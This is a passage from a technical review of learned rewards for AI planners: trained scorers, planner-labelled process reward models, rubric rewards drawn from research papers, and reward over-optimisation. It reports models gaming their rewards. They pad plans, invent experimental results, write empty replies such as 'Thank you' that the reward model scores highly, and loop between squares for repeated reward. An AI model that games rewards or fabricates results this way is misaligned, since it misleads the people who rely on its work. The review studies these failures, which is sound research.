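| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.2 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 15.2 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

The scorer clearly helps on average, but the agent has to do many times as much work and the gains are uneven. Compared with a single run of its most likely actions, tree search raised the largest agent's score from 50.4 to 66.8 in Webshop, but only from 55.1 to 55.9 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Phi with Reflexion scored 9.6 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, slightly below the 10.0 of a random run, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

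Tests on ScienceWorld suggest that a small trained scorer can beat a much larger prompted one. With best-of-n selection, the Phi agent scored 20.0 when the trained VILA-3B ranked its attempts and 16.0 when a prompted Llama 3.1 70B did.

The scorer can also do worse than random selection if it is trained on the wrong objective or on too little data. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the 70-billion-parameter agent scored 53.9 with a single random run, which is also the average score expected from choosing at random among several runs. Best-of-n selection with a scorer trained to compare pairs of trajectories raised this to 57.3, but a scorer trained to label single trajectories as successes or failures lowered it to 47.2. The score was 52.1 when the pairwise scorer was trained on a fifth of the pairs, and 50.6 with a twenty-fifth. The three smaller agents still did better than a random run with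 the reduced data, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the method works well with little data holds for them but not for the 70-billion-parameter agent, which was the strongest.

Developers can also add a rule to the learned score at inference time. In Webshop, subtracting the product's price from the score lowered the average price under tree search from $97.90 to $69.00, but it also lowered the task score from 66.8 to 62.4. The right weight for this penalty is hard to set in advance because a score trained on pairs has no natural unit to compare with dollars.

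### Labels from a classical planner

If a task has a PDDL description, software can label steps exactly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, by Pisano and Navigli, does this with Fast Downward, set up so that it always finds a shortest plan. Starting from the initial state, the algorithm repeats four operations until it reaches the goal:

1. It draws several random actions, some of them illegal.
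2. It labels each one by checking whether the action is legal and, if so, asking the planner for a shortest plan from the resulting state.
3. It translates each action into an English sentence using a template and stores it with its label.
4. It takes the first action of a shortest plan and moves to the next state.

The labels form a five-point scale:

| Result of the action | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
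| Not executable | 0 | Picking up B while A is on it |
| Dead end: the goal is out of reach | 0.25 | Pushing a Sokoban box into a corner where it doesn't belong |
| Backtracking: the best continuation returns to an earlier state | 0.5 | Stacking A on D after lifting it off B |
| Suboptimal: legal, but part of no shortest plan | 0.75 | Picking up a spanner that the repair job doesn't need |
| Optimal: part of a shortest plan | 1 | Unstacking A from B |

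The resulting dataset has 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, or about 67 steps per problem. Generating it doesn't require GPUs, but sampling continuations does.

Pisano and Navigli used these labels to train several PRMs further. Zhang and colleagues' PRM, built with their agreement filter, was the strongest existing one of its size. The tests measured how well it found the first error in a chain of steps. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed chains in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of flawless chains that it passes.

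| Test | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, domains used in training | 44.0 | 92.1 |
| Planning, the unseen Rooms domain | 17.3 | 90.3 |
| Mathematics, average of four benchmarks | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic | 28.2 | 31.8 |

In Rooms, an agent has to turn off all the lights, but each door breaks after the agent uses it. The original PRM approved almost every chain in this domain. It passed all the flawless ones but found the first error in only 9.5% of the flawed ones. After training, it found the first error in 83.1% of flawed chains and still passed 98.9% of flawless ones. This is strong evidence that the ability to find errors carries over to new planning domains, at least when the templates and the kinds of mistakes stay the same.

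The evidence for wider benefits is weaker. The PRM's average in mathematics was stable, but it became slightly more likely to judge solutions wrong. On olympiad problems, for instance, it found slightly more errors than before but passed 81.1% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. Pisano and Navigli also report an average improvement of 13.4% in mathematics across four PRMs. This figure averages relative gains, and most of it comes from one PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, which rose from 30.4 to 44.0. The other three gained at most 2.4 points. For every PRM except the strongest, the comparison also doubled the training data, so part of the gain may come from more examples of any kind.

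### Is a dead end better than an illegal move?

The scale assigns 0.25 to a dead end and 0 to an illegal action. For a complete plan that VAL will check, the difference hardly matters, because either mistake makes the plan fail. For an agent acting in an environment, the order looks wrong, because the agent can't undo a dead end. An illegal action often produces only an error message and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can try something else.

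The scale could teach a planner the wrong preference if it were used as a reward. If GRPO compares one action that leads to a dead end with two illegal actions, it will reinforce the dead-end action as strongly as if that action were the only correct one in the group.

Adding up the labels over a whole plan would also let an agent score well by repeating moves. An agent that keeps stacking A on D and lifting it off again earns at least 0.5 per move, so thirteen such moves earn more than the six points of a perfect plan. Potential-based shaping that uses the number of actions still needed would avoid this. A dead end has no such number, so developers would have to assign it a lower potential than any solvable state, which would also correct its place on the scale.

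The two middle labels are imprecise. A detour that adds one action and one that adds twenty can both get 0.75. Ties between shortest plans can also make a label arbitrary. Suppose a Sokoban robot needs to walk two squares east across open floor but steps north instead. It can then step back south and go east, or go east and then south, and both routes take three moves. The software checks only the plan the planner returns, so the same step north could get 0.5 or 0.75.

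None of this matters much for finding errors, which is what Pisano and Navigli designed the data for, but the shortage of dead ends may matter more. Most labels are 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.25 is rare because many of the domains remain solvable from almost any state. The network therefore has the fewest examples from which to learn to recognise when a goal has become unreachable, an ability that Huang and colleagues found hardly improves with model size. The published results don't separate the types of error, so a high F1 could come mainly from spotting illegal actions.

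### From finding errors to better plans

Pisano and Navigli measured only error detection. They didn't use the network to choose among plans, guide a search or train a planner, so the rise from 44.0 to 92.1 doesn't show that any model plans better. A planner trained against the network might also learn to exploit its remaining mistakes.

The training data differ from real planning in several ways. The shortest plans average 7.94 actions, ranging from 3.84 in Tower of Hanoi to 14.25 in Sokoban. Pisano and Navigli deliberately left out long plans because PRMs find them hard to learn from, but current language models solve sliding puzzles that need 40 moves or more. The template sentences are also stiffer than the reasoning that language models write, so the researchers mixed them with other data in most of their experiments. Finally, the algorithm always moves on by taking an optimal action,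 so every labelled step starts from a state that a perfect planner would have reached. The data therefore contain no examples of choosing the next step after a mistake, which real agents often have to do.

Where a PDDL description exists, VAL and a planner can already do what the network does, so the network would be more useful for tasks without one, such as travel planning or tool use. The closest evidence for this is the 3.6-point gain on science and logic questions, which are not planning tasks.

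## What happens when grading criteria are extracted from research papers?

A research plan has no PDDL description, so neither VAL nor a classical planner can label its steps, and carrying it out may take months. But a published paper records a problem, the method researchers chose and how they tested it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals and grading criteria from papers, then trained a planner on them. The criteria are data-derived, but a language model applies them, so the reward also depends on learned judgement.

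### From a paper to a goal and ten criteria

The extraction has four steps:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three insights that are new to it.
2. For each insight, it writes a research goal and 15 criteria. The goal describes the situation the researchers were in, including their constraints, without giving away their solution. Each criterion should test something that any good plan must have.
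3. It writes a reference solution with the paper and the criteria in view.
4. Claude-4-Sonnet cuts the 15 criteria to ten, scores the goal, the criteria and the reference solution, and keeps the best candidate from each paper.

The machine-learning dataset has 6,872 training goals from papers at two leading conferences and 685 test goals from papers those conferences selected as among their best. Goel and colleagues built two more datasets, one from medical papers and one from preprints in eight quantitative fields.

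One test goal is to develop a framework that rewrites the documentation for software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The framework must be fully automated, work for many tools and keep up as the tools change. Five of the ten criteria check requirements stated in the goal, and the other five check things that aren't in it, such as trying the tools in varied ways and stopping the revisions once successive versions barely differ.

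### Grading with a hidden rubric

The planner, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is given only the goal. A frozen copy of the model, taken before training, grades the plans using the criteria and the reference solution. Checking a plan against the criteria is easier than writing a plan without them, so the copy can give useful feedback even though it is no more capable than the planner.

Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own hardware graded too leniently, so they instruct the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first. For each criterion, the grader then finds the part of the plan that addresses it and names any of seven general guidelines that part violates. The guidelines require that part to cover the whole criterion, specify how to do the work, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid unnecessary cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of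 the plan. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation.

This is a strict standard. If each part of a plan independently passed each of the seven guidelines 90% of the time, the plan would satisfy only about 48% of its criteria (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). On the machine-learning goals, plans from GPT-5-Thinking, the best model in the comparison, satisfied about 46%.

The reward is

r = (criteria satisfied / criteria in the rubric) − p

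where p is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the tags that mark its beginning and end, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that satisfies seven of ten criteria earns 0.7. At 760 words it would earn −0.3, and even a perfect plan of that length would earn 0, no more than a short plan that satisfies nothing.

Goel and colleagues added the 750-word limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion, and language-model judges also tend to favour long answers. The model can reason at length before it writes the plan, and this reasoning does not count towards the limit.

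Training uses GRPO with eight plans per goal. The grader needs its own server, as large as the one that trains the planner.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the initial model's for 100 test goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, versus 7.3 for the initial model's.

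| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained model therefore writes more thorough plans that are harder to carry out. The reward helps explain this, because each of the ten criteria encourages the planner to add something, and only the guideline on cost and effort discourages additions. Goel and colleagues suspect that their grader applied that guideline badly.

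All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, 31 times in favour of the trained model and twice against it. This is close to what would happen if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on every goal. All three would then favour it on 34% of goals (0.7³) and oppose it on 3% (0.3³). The experts clearly favoured the trained model overall, but there is little sign in their votes that they agreed on which particular plans were worse.

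The experts also rated 84% of the criteria at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means that a good plan would probably have to satisfy the criterion. A 3 means that the criterion describes a design choice and a good plan could do something else. On average, one or two criteria in each rubric may therefore penalise a sound plan for departing from the paper. The stopping rule in the documentation example could be one of them. The trained model's plan guards against bad revisions differently, by testing each one on a small share of tool calls before adopting it, but all three models that graded the plan marked the criterion as unmet.

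### Do model graders agree with the experts?

Goel and colleagues had no expert ratings for medicine and the other sciences and relied on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet as judges. Averaged over the three judges, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 25.6% to 31.4% in machine learning, from 39.6% to 45.0% in medicine and from 27.3% to 30.6% on the preprints. Goel and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 12% to 22%, which are three to six percentage points in absolute terms.

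The model trained on medical papers also improved on the other two datasets, and it did better on the preprints than the model trained on them. It must have learned something general about writing plans, because the criteria differ from goal to goal. That could be thoroughness, or a style that language-model graders reward in any field.

The expert study gives some idea of how reliable the judges are. When the three models compared the same pairs of plans, their majority matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.297). If the experts' votes were independent, their majority would favour the trained model's plan on about 78% of goals, so a judge that always chose that plan would agree with the experts more often than the three models' majority did, although its kappa would be zero. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts most (kappa 0.44) and Claude-4-Sonnet least (50.0% agreement,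 kappa 0.08).

On individual criteria, the models were much stricter than the experts. Each model agreed with the experts' majority at least 89% of the time when the majority found a criterion unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it found the criterion satisfied. Part of this gap arose because the experts tended to count a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, despite instructions to be strict.

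Claude-4-Sonnet's verdicts also differed depending on whether it used the rubric. By its rubric grading, training raised the share of criteria satisfied on medical goals from 38.8% to 43.5%. But it preferred the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time when it compared the plans directly, without the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split for answers to medical and science questions, even when they trained with a strong grader. They suggest that rubrics reward completeness but leave other faults unspecified, so a better grader alone does not solve the problem.

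### Where the two graders parted

To test whether the plans were getting better or only scoring higher with the training grader, Goel and colleagues had Claude-4-Sonnet grade them at intervals during training, using the same rubrics. The training grader's scores rose throughout. Claude's scores also rose at first, but the two diverged from about step 120. This is the usual pattern of over-optimisation, with a stronger model's scores used as a proxy for true quality.

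The two graders' scores diverged at different times for different guidelines. Both graders' scores for how specific the plans were rose until about step 140, after which only the training grader's kept rising. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude's fell.

The plans changed in ways that fit these curves. At steps 180 and 260, they contained superfluous detail, including numerical results of experiments that the model could not have run. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training grader wrongly counted such detail as specificity. They chose the step-100 checkpoint for machine learning, and the experts rated plans from it.

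Even when training stopped at step 100, the experts found the model's plans less feasible than the initial model's. The total score did not show this, because gains on other guidelines outweighed the loss on cost and effort. A developer who watched only the total would have seen no problem before step 120.

A grader of this kind may be easy to exploit because its mistakes mostly favour the planner. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a Qwen3-30B-A3B model's grading of medical and science answers with that of a panel of three stronger models. In 37.1% of its verdicts on medical answers and 31.0% on science answers, the model counted a criterion as met when most of the panel did not. It made the opposite error in at most 1.5%. Lenient errors may be less common with research plans, because the instruction to list weaknesses first makes the grader stricter.

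The evidence for a turning point near step 120 is weaker than the curves make it look. It comes from Claude, which agreed with the experts less than the other two models did on which plan was better, although it was about as close to them on individual criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) warns that a stronger judge "is not ground truth", and that applies here too. The experts never rated plans from later checkpoints, so we don't know whether they would have placed the decline at the same point. But they did confirm Claude's finding on cost and effort, and the invented results are a fault by any standard.

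### Which parts of the method matter

Goel and colleagues tested variations of their method on a smaller planner, Qwen3-4B. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans, so these results have the same weakness as the curves.

| Version | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 12.0% |
| Supervised training on the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B grader, drift penalty | 21.7% |
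| Same, but the grader has no reference solution | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, drift penalty | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, no drift penalty | 29.7% |
| 30B grader, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| 30B grader, goal-specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| 30B grader, no filtering of the training data | 28.8% |

Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the initial model raised the share of satisfied criteria from 23.3% to 29.7%. The penalty limits how much the planner can change, which restricts both improvement and exploitation. Goel and colleagues looked through the plans produced without the penalty and found more specific details, fewer unsupported claims and no noticeable reward hacking. This check is reassuring but informal, and in the main experiment the larger planner, also trained without the penalty, began to exploit its grader later in training.

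The larger grader seems to have helped only a little, from 21.7% to 23.3%, and the planner also trained for 200 steps with it instead of 100. Filtering the data made hardly any difference.

The specific criteria and the general guidelines were both needed. In direct comparisons, the three frontier models rated the full method above either half alone, but they rated its plans less feasible. On feasibility, the planner trained on all the criteria beat the one trained on general guidelines only 16.2% of the time. The goal-specific criteria therefore seem to cause much of the plans' complexity.

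Supervised training lowered the share of satisfied criteria from 12.0% to 3.4%, even though Goel and colleagues picked the checkpoint that best predicted unseen reference solutions. The model copied the style of those solutions, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements stated explicitly in the goal. The reference solutions themselves satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, although Llama-4-Maverick had written them with access to the paper and the rubric. Goel and colleagues attribute this low score to the model's vague summaries, which left out important details and reasons.

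### Criteria that repeat the question

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *PaperGym* that earlier datasets draw the goal and the criteria from the same parts of a paper. If a criterion repeats what the question says, a planner can earn credit for it by paraphrasing the question, a problem they call criterion leakage. To measure it, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone.

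| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | 3.7% |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA (questions from survey papers) | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints | 34.1% |

The two datasets by Goel and colleagues have the highest rates of criteria that repeat the goal. On average, about three of the ten criteria for a machine-learning goal do this, and five do in the documentation example.

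Wang and colleagues reduce leakage by drawing the question and the reference answer from different parts of each paper. A language model divides the paper into research goal, background, method and experimental design. It writes the question from only the goal and background, and the reference answer from only the method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and the reference answer together. It merges the two lists, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by importance to the reference answer and keeps the top ten. The dataset has 20,000 questions from computer science, physics and economics.

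The same language model wrote the criteria and estimated the 3.7%. Still, the difference from 31.3% is too large to dismiss, and the separation is a good reason to expect it.

It is less clear how much harm leakage does. A rubric should check some stated requirements, because a plan that ignores a stated constraint is bad. Paraphrasing the goal also earns less credit under Goel and colleagues' grading than the objection implies, because the plan must specify how it will meet each requirement. In the documentation example, the goal requires the framework to work for many tools. Both the initial and the trained model's plans repeat this, yet all three frontier judges marked the criterion as unmet because the plans would use too many resources. A more lenient grader might have accepted the claim, so leakage is more dangerous when the grader is weak.

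Removing leakage can make grading unfair to good plans. A planner can't infer a non-leaking criterion from the question, so it has to arrive at the same idea independently, and an equally good plan may never do so. For a test set on experimental design, Wang and colleagues ask for criteria whose necessity nobody could guess without knowing the reference solution. Such a criterion is hard to satisfy by paraphrase, but it can also reward guessing what one group of researchers happened to do. GPT-5.1 satisfied 34% of the criteria on this test, compared with 62% on Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals. Wang and colleagues report no expert ratings of their criteria, so there is no figure comparable to the 84% to show how many of them a good plan needs.

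One of their own experiments also raises doubts about how much the papers' solutions contribute. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using criteria written from the question alone, criteria written with the reference answer in view, or both, and tested it on held-out questions about methods and about experimental design. The respective scores were 13.2 and 10.2 with question-only criteria, 12.3 and 9.3 with reference-based criteria, and 14.2 and 10.5 with both. The differences are small and a language model graded the tests, but the results don't support the idea that the most useful criteria come from the paper's solution.

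### Using the same rubric twice

A rubric reward reduces ten separate verdicts to one number per plan. To get more from the criteria, Wang and colleagues add a stage before GRPO called on-policy self-distillation. The model writes a plan y after seeing only the question x. The same model then acts as its own teacher by reading the plan with the rubric R in view. At each token n, training reduces the distance D between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

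D( π(· | x, R, y₍<n₎), π(· | x, y₍<n₎) )

Training updates only the version without the rubric, bringing its output closer to what the model would have written had it known the criteria. The model therefore gets feedback on every token, and no grader has to score the plan.

In the GRPO stage, a frozen copy of the model grades each plan, except that the 1.7-billion-parameter model needs a 4-billion-parameter grader because it grades too poorly itself. The reward is

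r = 0.7 × r_specific + 0.3 × r_general

where r_specific is the share of the ten specific criteria that the plan meets and r_general is the share of the seven general guidelines. A plan that meets eight of ten criteria and five of seven guidelines earns 0.56 + 0.21 = 0.77. Under Goel and colleagues' scheme, a violation cancels the criterion it affects, so a serious flaw in one part of the plan can't be offset by a good score elsewhere.

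Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 10,000 computer-science questions. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 23.1 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

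The two stages together did best at every model size, and they did better in this order than in reverse. GRPO alone barely helped the smallest model. Wang and colleagues explain that when all of a model's plans are weak, the differences between their rewards are mostly noise, which GRPO amplifies. As in the earlier study, supervised training on reference answers achieved little.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded all these results, and it had also written the criteria for two of the five benchmarks. On ResearchQA, it scored its own answers higher than any other model's. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model beat the much larger Kimi K2.6 on that benchmark, by 73.5 to 73.2, but ResearchQA tests answers to scholarly questions rather than plans. On Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, which ask for plans, their model scored 23.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54.5.

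Wang and colleagues also compared their dataset, PaperGym-20k, with RubricHub Science by using self-distillation to train one copy of the smallest model on each. Three language models ranked the plans that both copies and the untrained model wrote for Goel and colleagues' 685 test goals. The copy trained on PaperGym-20k had the best plan for 58.1% of the goals, the other trained copy for 28.2% and the untrained model for 13.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to the quality of their data. But their copy was trained on computer-science research questions and tested on machine-learning goals, so much of the lead could come from a closer match in subject. A fairer test of leakage would use the same papers twice, with and without the separation.

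Low leakage did not prevent reward hacking. In direct comparisons with the untrained model, the smallest model won 73.6% of the time after self-distillation but only 68.2% after GRPO, although GRPO had raised its rubric scores. Its win rate for novel insight rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, while its win rate fell from 72.0% to 62.1% for scientific soundness and from 71.9% to 66.3% for quality of execution. Wang and colleagues found that the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria, and that the added complexity made the plans worse in other respects. Their reward formula has no term for length. Goel and colleagues cap plans at 750 words, but their planner still added needless complexity within that limit.

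### Plans that nobody carried out

Neither study tests whether the plans work. Goel and colleagues explain that medicine has no adequate simulator, that trial and error on real patients would raise ethical problems, and that even in machine learning, agents still struggled to carry out research at the time of writing. Their closest evidence is that experts who read the plans predicted, in 73.4% of comparisons, that the trained model's plan would lead to better outcomes. The experts also found those plans harder to execute.

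The criteria can't fill this gap, because both methods deliberately leave out the papers' results. A planner could not know those results in advance, so grading a plan on them would be unfair. Without the results, however, a criterion records only that the researchers took a step, not whether it contributed to their success. For machine-learning goals that need only small experiments, researchers could carry out the plans from both the initial and the trained model and compare the results.

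## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a learned planning reward?

The training grader's scores for Goel and colleagues' research planner kept rising after about step 120, but scores from a stronger model no longer rose with them. A learned reward can increase without a matching improvement in quality for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. Most of the evidence comes from instruction following, mathematics and search agents, because few experiments have trained planners against learned rewards for long enough to see these failures.

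### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the general pattern on GPT-3-era models. Human ratings at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

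They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy. This is zero if the two are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed two curves:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both constants, fitted to each method's data, change smoothly with the size of the proxy, except that in reinforcement learning a single α fits proxies of every size.

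For best-of-n, quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 147 samples. Sixteen samples would give 90% of the maximum gain, and 60,000 would give only 66%.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. The gain then declines more gently than it does for best-of-n. Whatever the constants, at twice the distance of its own peak, best-of-n has lost all its gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its peak gain. These values of α and β are only illustrative, and distances can't be compared between the methods because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

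Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The gold score at a given distance was the same with or without a penalty for drifting from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings.

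Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If they are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, they account for part of every gain in score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The decline suggests that the policy has found answers that the proxy systematically overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data.

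*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences. This largely settles the question that *Direct Preference Optimization* had left open. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so fixing one known bias in a reward isn't enough to prevent it.

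Neither study tested plans, and a model judged quality in both, so the curve for a planner may have a different shape. Developers can stop training at the peak, but they can find it only with a measure that training does not use. VAL can easily provide one for PDDL problems, while for research plans, experts need to rate plans from several checkpoints.

### Padding a plan with adequate steps

When a PRM scores the steps of a plan, standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. A plan with ten steps scored 0.6 each therefore totals 6.0, while one with three steps scored 0.95 each totals only 2.85, so a planner can raise its reward by padding a plan with mediocre steps.

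*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases credit on the worst step instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing. Under this rule, the three-step plan wins by 0.95 to 0.6. The paper's experiments are in mathematics, which has to stand in for planning here. The table applies both rules to a plan whose third step is faulty, and shows the values before training subtracts the group average.

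| Step | Score from the PRM | Credit by summing | Credit by worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing gives the faulty step positive credit because a good step follows it. To implement the worst-step rule, the software only has to reweight the scores before adding them up:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

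A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1.

In one experiment, researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When credit was calculated by summing step rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to mistakes in the solution, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

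Training with worst-step credit stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint matched the accuracy of a model trained on known answers in about 30% of the training steps. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for this checkpoint, but the five scores listed average 48.3, the same as for the model trained on known answers.

At about training step 270, this model also began to exploit the PRM. It wrote "Thank you" or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A travel planner could exploit the same weakness by writing "First I will check the train times" and stopping. Cheng and colleagues found reward hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

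To remedy this, they added rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. This kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3, but most of the gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. The other two models gained two and three points overall.

Training can also collapse when the reward includes a check against known answers. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the answer check four steps earlier. Counting such answers as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

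For formal planning problems, VAL could replace the known answers, since an empty plan fails unless the goal has already been met. But worst-step credit has two weaknesses that matter more in planning than in mathematics. It doesn't discourage harmless padding, because adding five steps that each score 0.95 leaves the minimum unchanged. It also gives no credit for anything after the worst step, so an agent that recovers from a failed booking gets no more reward than one that gives up.

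### Step rewards that add up to the outcome

Summing is safe if the step rewards add up to something worth having. Potential-based shaping relies on this idea, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, apply it to search agents, which answer questions by looking things up in several rounds. After each search, the model writes a short answer using only what it has found so far. Software compares this answer with the known one by F1, here a measure of the words they share, which gives a score γₜ after search t. The search then earns

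rₜ = α(γₜ − γₜ₋₁)

where α, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the step rewards. Over T searches, the intermediate scores cancel and leave α(γ_T − γ₀).

Suppose the scores after three searches are 0.4, 0.4 and 1, starting from 0. The searches earn 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The second earns nothing because it found nothing new, and more searches like it would also earn nothing. An agent can't gain reward by losing useful information and finding it again, because the loss lowers its reward by as much as the recovery raises it. The agent does get a bonus for ending with good evidence, in addition to the reward for its final answer. Strict potential-based shaping would remove this bonus by resetting the final score to zero.

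Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OASES reached an average F1 of 50.0 on five question sets, compared with 45.9 for the strongest alternative. The step rewards account for only part of this lead. Removing them lowered F1 by 1.8 points on HotpotQA, 1.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.1 on MuSiQue. The step rewards take little compute, because the intermediate answers make up only about 15% of the text the model generates in training.

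The method needs known answers and a quick way to score an unfinished run. A search agent can answer in a few words at any point, but an itinerary has to be completed before a program can check it against the user's constraints, so scoring every step would take about as much compute as sampling continuations. The method also doesn't penalize useless searches, so developers who want short runs have to add a length penalty.

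Assigning credit to individual steps more accurately can't correct a reward that measures the wrong outcome. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts small grid puzzles in which the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In its version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, even after noting in its reasoning that it was doing so. Training open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure, and finer credit assignment did not close it. The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward, before they had discovered the safe one. Programs computed these rewards, but a learned reward that favoured the wrong outcome could cause the same problem.

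### When the plans change and the judge does not

Developers train a judge on the plans available at the time. As the planner improves, it writes plans that the judge has never seen, and the judge may be less accurate on these than on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing which model wrote the intermediate answers that determine the step rewards. In the full version of OASES, the model that searches also writes these answers, and training rewards it for getting them right.

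| Model that writes the intermediate answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search model, trained for both tasks | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Search model, trained only to search | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 7B, frozen | 57.7 | 57.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, frozen | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
| None: no step rewards and no second task | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |

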